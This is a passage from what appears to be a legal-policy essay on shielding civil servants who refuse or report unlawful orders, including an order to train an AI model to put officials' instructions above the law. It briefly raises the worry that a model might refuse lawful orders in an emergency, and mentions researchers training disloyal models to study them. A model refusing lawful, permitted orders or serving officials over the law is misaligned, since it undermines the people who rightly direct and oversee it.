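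The bill wouldn't amend section 2302, so the President could still exclude jobs from that section's protections for reasons of good administration. It also wouldn't help staff whom a new developer hired under its own statute. Its main drawback is that it would make it harder for a president to replace career staff he thought were obstructing him.

When OPM published its final rule, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat and a co-sponsor, promised to fight the schedule, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The House hadn't passed its version by April 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Saving the Civil Service Act*, and the Senate's was still in committee in June. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

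### A right to refuse for intelligence staff and contractors

Intelligence staff would gain a protected right to refuse if Congress added refusal to their reprisal law. No bill appears to propose it.

Senator Gary Peters's Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would protect contractors' employees who refuse an order that would break a law related to their contract. It would also bar federal officials from asking a company to retaliate.

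The law for nuclear workers is a reasonable model. It requires them to tell their employer what is illegal about a task before refusing it. An intelligence agency would object that a refusal during an urgent operation could lead to deaths. Congress could meet much of this objection by letting managers reassign the task immediately. The agency could then still act quickly, but the search in Order A would go ahead unless several people refused. The engineer would at least keep her job, and her written reasons would be on file before the search began.

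A right to refuse wouldn't help either group against Order B. It would also protect employees less at an intelligence agency than elsewhere if only the executive branch enforced it, as it now enforces the reprisal law.

### A claim in federal court

Most civil servants can reach a court only through the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which are closed to staff in Schedule Policy/Career. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wants Congress to undo the schedule's effects and let whistleblowers sue in federal court, with a jury if they ask. According to POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*, a recent bipartisan bill would have opened the courts to whistleblowers whose cases the MSPB hadn't decided in time, but it failed in the Senate.

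*When One Door Closes* (Stern and Dellinger, 2026) argues that federal employees should already be able to take their cases to trial court. Dellinger is the Special Counsel whom Trump fired, and Stern worked in his office and on his lawsuit. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 doesn't expressly bar federal employees from the trial courts, but in *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012) the Supreme Court inferred that Congress meant to bar them because it had created such an elaborate system of review elsewhere. Stern and Dellinger reply that this system depended on an independent MSPB and OSC, and that courts have since struck down the rules that made both independent.

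In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said something similar in a case about limits on what immigration judges may say in public. The court said Congress may have closed the trial courts "only because it understood that the President could not exercise unfettered control" over the two bodies, as quoted by the law blog Notice & Comment. It sent the case back for the trial judge to look into this.

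Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, dissenting when the full court declined to rehear the case, objected to "unelected judges" updating the meaning of a statute that Congress hadn't changed. In a brief that Senator Mike Lee published on his website, King, Ray and colleagues also call the ruling an intrusion on Congress's prerogative. Whether or not the ruling was correct, this objection wouldn't apply to a new statute, because Congress itself would be making the change.

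A direct claim in court would mainly give employees an independent judge, since Executive Order 14215 doesn't bind the courts. It would probably be faster too. Maurene Comey, the fired prosecutor, won in court after 15 months, while Arthur Fisher of the Bureau of Indian Affairs waited more than seven years for the MSPB.

It could also help establish whether Order A was legal, which people on a secret list could seldom get a court to decide. *Civil Servant Suits*, a note in the Yale Law Journal, suggests that civil servants can bring disputes about official illegality that ordinary citizens can't. An engineer fired for refusing the search would have an obvious injury, and to rule on her claim, a judge would have to decide whether the search was lawful.

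Lawsuits would have drawbacks. Trial judges know less about federal employment than the MSPB does, as Stern and Dellinger concede, and agencies would have to hand over documents, though not state secrets. A court also could not help an engineer who refused Order B if it found the training lawful.

For these reasons Stern and Dellinger treat direct lawsuits as a temporary fix. They want Congress to turn the MSPB into a specialist court outside the executive branch, like the Tax Court, or to give its cases to the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges the President can't remove. They would abolish OSC or move it into the legislative branch, on the model of the Government Accountability Office.

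They wrote in March 2026, before *Slaughter*, and the decision leaves about half of their plan intact. The majority expressly declined to decide whether Congress can protect the judges of such courts from removal. It also said that the power to go to court on the government's behalf belongs to the executive, while powers "of an investigative and informative nature" can assist Congress. A congressional OSC could therefore investigate a fired engineer's complaint and publish its findings, but it probably couldn't prosecute her agency.

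### Suspending the punishment

Even a court that finds a firing illegal may not undo it. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) describes a case in which Judge William Alsup ruled that the administration had unlawfully dismissed thousands of probationary employees, but refused to order them back to work because "too much water has passed under the bridge". Many had found other jobs, and agencies had reorganised.

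Congress could instead require an agency to keep an employee in her position until her retaliation claim is decided. The MSPB can already pause a punishment when OSC asks, or when the employee asks and shows that she is likely to win. No bill appears to make that pause automatic. The closest model is the law for airline workers. If the Labor Department finds reasonable cause to believe that an airline fired someone for reporting a safety violation, it orders the airline to take her back while the case continues.

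An automatic rule would attract abuse. An engineer who expected to be fired for poor work could refuse a task, cite a statute and stay on the payroll for a year. The airline version discourages this by requiring an investigator to find first that the claim has some basis. Congress could also set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and let the agency reassign the disputed task.

A statute protecting employees who refuse unlawful orders would have to protect their security clearances as well as their jobs. Otherwise, an agency could comply by revoking an engineer's clearance and paying her to stay home while her colleagues carried out the order she refused. Even if Congress covered clearances, judges would hesitate to order an agency to share secrets with someone it called a security risk.

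Suspension would not stop either order, but it would keep a witness to Order A on the job, which may be more valuable than a refusal. It would do the same for an engineer who reported test results from Order B, provided her report was a protected disclosure.

### Cleared lawyers and a direct line to Congress

The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard showed how easily an accused official's own office can hold up an employee and her lawyer. Congress could give intelligence staff the right to consult a lawyer who already holds a clearance. The government has cleared private lawyers in harder circumstances, allowing those who represented prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to read classified evidence in a secure building. But an agency that chose the lawyers could also get rid of them, as Trump tried to do with Mark Zaid, so it would be safer for a court or an inspector general to choose them.

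The other half of this reform would let staff go directly to the intelligence committees. In March 1998 the Senate voted 93 to 1 for a bill to inform executive branch staff that they could take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) replied that the bill was unconstitutional because it would let any employee reveal secrets without the President's approval. Congress settled for the procedure that runs through the inspector general, but stated in the same act that the law doesn't require prior approval for such disclosures.

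A direct line to Congress would take some control from the agencies. More people would handle secrets, and a member of Congress might leak one. Some complaints would be trivial. But an employee with a usable way to report misuse has less reason to go to a journalist.

This reform would do more than the others against both orders. A committee could hear about Order A on the day the engineer received it, instead of three weeks or eight months later, and could demand an explanation while officials were still using the list. It could also hear about Order B if Congress dropped the rule that excludes differences of opinion about policy. Congress is entitled to know what priorities an agency trains into a model, even if the training is lawful. For staff outside the intelligence agencies, Congress would only have to add a remedy to the existing statute on employees' right to give Congress information.

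The weakness is that, although the committees can hold hearings and withhold funding, a chairman from the President's party may decide not to.

### A law that Order B would break

None of these reforms would give an engineer a protected right to refuse Order B, because that right depends on the order violating a law, which Congress would have to pass. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors have proposed that AI agents, especially those in government, refuse to act illegally. A narrower rule would forbid agencies from training a model to put any official's instructions above the law.

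A one-sentence prohibition of this kind would let employees use several existing protections. Section 2302 would cover a refusal to do the training, a report of the training would allege a violation of law, and an intelligence employee could call it an urgent concern. OLC could still try to argue that the statute did not apply, but it would have to do so in an opinion that others might eventually read.

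Congress would have to allow safety researchers to train disobedient or disloyal models in order to study them. It would also have to address the Pentagon's worry that a model might refuse a lawful order in an emergency. A rule against placing instructions above the law doesn't settle what a model should do when the law is unclear, and much would depend on whose legal advice the developer trained the model to accept.

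### Whether a right to refuse invades the President's power

Opponents could object that any of these statutes interferes with the President's control of his own staff. *Slaughter*, which allowed Trump to fire a trade commissioner without cause, strengthens that objection. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts "may saddle" the President "with those with whom he cannot work". He drew on Chief Justice Taft, who wrote in 1926 that a president who couldn't remove his officers couldn't take care that the laws be faithfully executed.

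An engineer who refuses an order looks like someone the President can't work with, and voters can't remove her. Caruso (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that the old rule produced officials "with no meaningful check on their power".

It's unclear whether the decision covers engineers. Roberts wrote about the President's "subordinates", which Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called "extraordinarily broad" in the ABA Journal. Justice Sotomayor noted in her dissent that the government hadn't denied that its logic extended to lower officials. Justice Connection's *DOJ Employees Need a Clear Answer on the Constitutionality of Their Firings* reports that the MSPB had already moved partway in this direction when it accepted that two fired immigration judges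 had received "all the pretermination process they were due: none".

The narrower reading has better support. Gorsuch described the holding as covering "principal officers", those whose only superior is the President, and mentioned the protection of rank-and-file staff without suggesting that it was now invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* reads the decision as leaving open whether the President can directly remove inferior officers. Bednar thinks the only defensible reading limits the decision to principal officers, but expects the administration to cite the broader wording.

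The argument for a right to refuse begins with the same clause of the Constitution. The President must take care that the *laws* be faithfully executed, so an employee who refuses to break one is helping the President do his duty, even if he objects. The Supreme Court took this view in 1838, after the Postmaster General paid some mail contractors only part of the money Congress had ordered him to pay. His lawyers argued that he answered to the President alone. The Court replied that reading the President's duty to execute the laws as a power to forbid their execution was "a novel construction of the constitution, and entirely inadmissible".

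Sotomayor thinks *Slaughter* turns the duty "into a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Roberts would deny it. He wrote that the President is "not all powerful" and cited the 1952 decision that stopped Truman's Commerce Secretary from running steel mills Truman had told him to seize. In that case the Court checked the President through the subordinate who carried out his order.

Bednar adds that presidents depend on staff to notice illegality. In a recent survey, only 22.5% of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In a similar 2024 survey, 72% thought they could do so without fear of reprisal. The questions weren't identical, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the recent survey, but the gap is large.

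### Who decides whether the order is lawful

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. If an order would break a valid statute, the President had no authority to give it, so he loses nothing when the law protects an employee who refused. If the order is lawful, he is entitled to have staff carry it out, and the present clause, read strictly, does not protect an employee who refuses. The remaining dispute is over who decides whether the order was lawful, and what happens to the employee until that is decided.

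If the President or the Attorney General decides whether an order is lawful, as Executive Order 14215 provides for federal employees, the right covers only refusals that the President accepts. Supporters can argue that interpreting a statute is part of carrying it out. *Slaughter* gives them some support because it treats an agency's power to fill in the details of a statute as executive. If a court decides, the President runs the same risk of being wrong as anyone else who relies on a lawyer. The better argument favours the courts, because the question in Order A is whether a statute limits the President, and it couldn't limit him if his own interpretation were final.

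A rule that protected every reasonable refusal would be fairer to engineers, but it would protect some people who had refused lawful orders, and the President's constitutional objection is strongest in those cases. Suspending a punishment raises the same problem, because for a few weeks the President might have to employ someone who had wrongly defied him. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting the agency reassign the work immediately, and by offering money instead of the old job to people whose refusals were reasonable but mistaken.

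A statute's protection would also depend on a person's rank. If the President appointed the developer's director with the Senate's consent and she answered only to him, she would probably be a principal officer, and after *Slaughter* he could fire her for refusing Order A even if a statute forbade it. A head of safety's protection would be less certain if she counted as an inferior officer. Congress has the clearest authority to protect ordinary engineers, but they are also the least likely to see the whole order.
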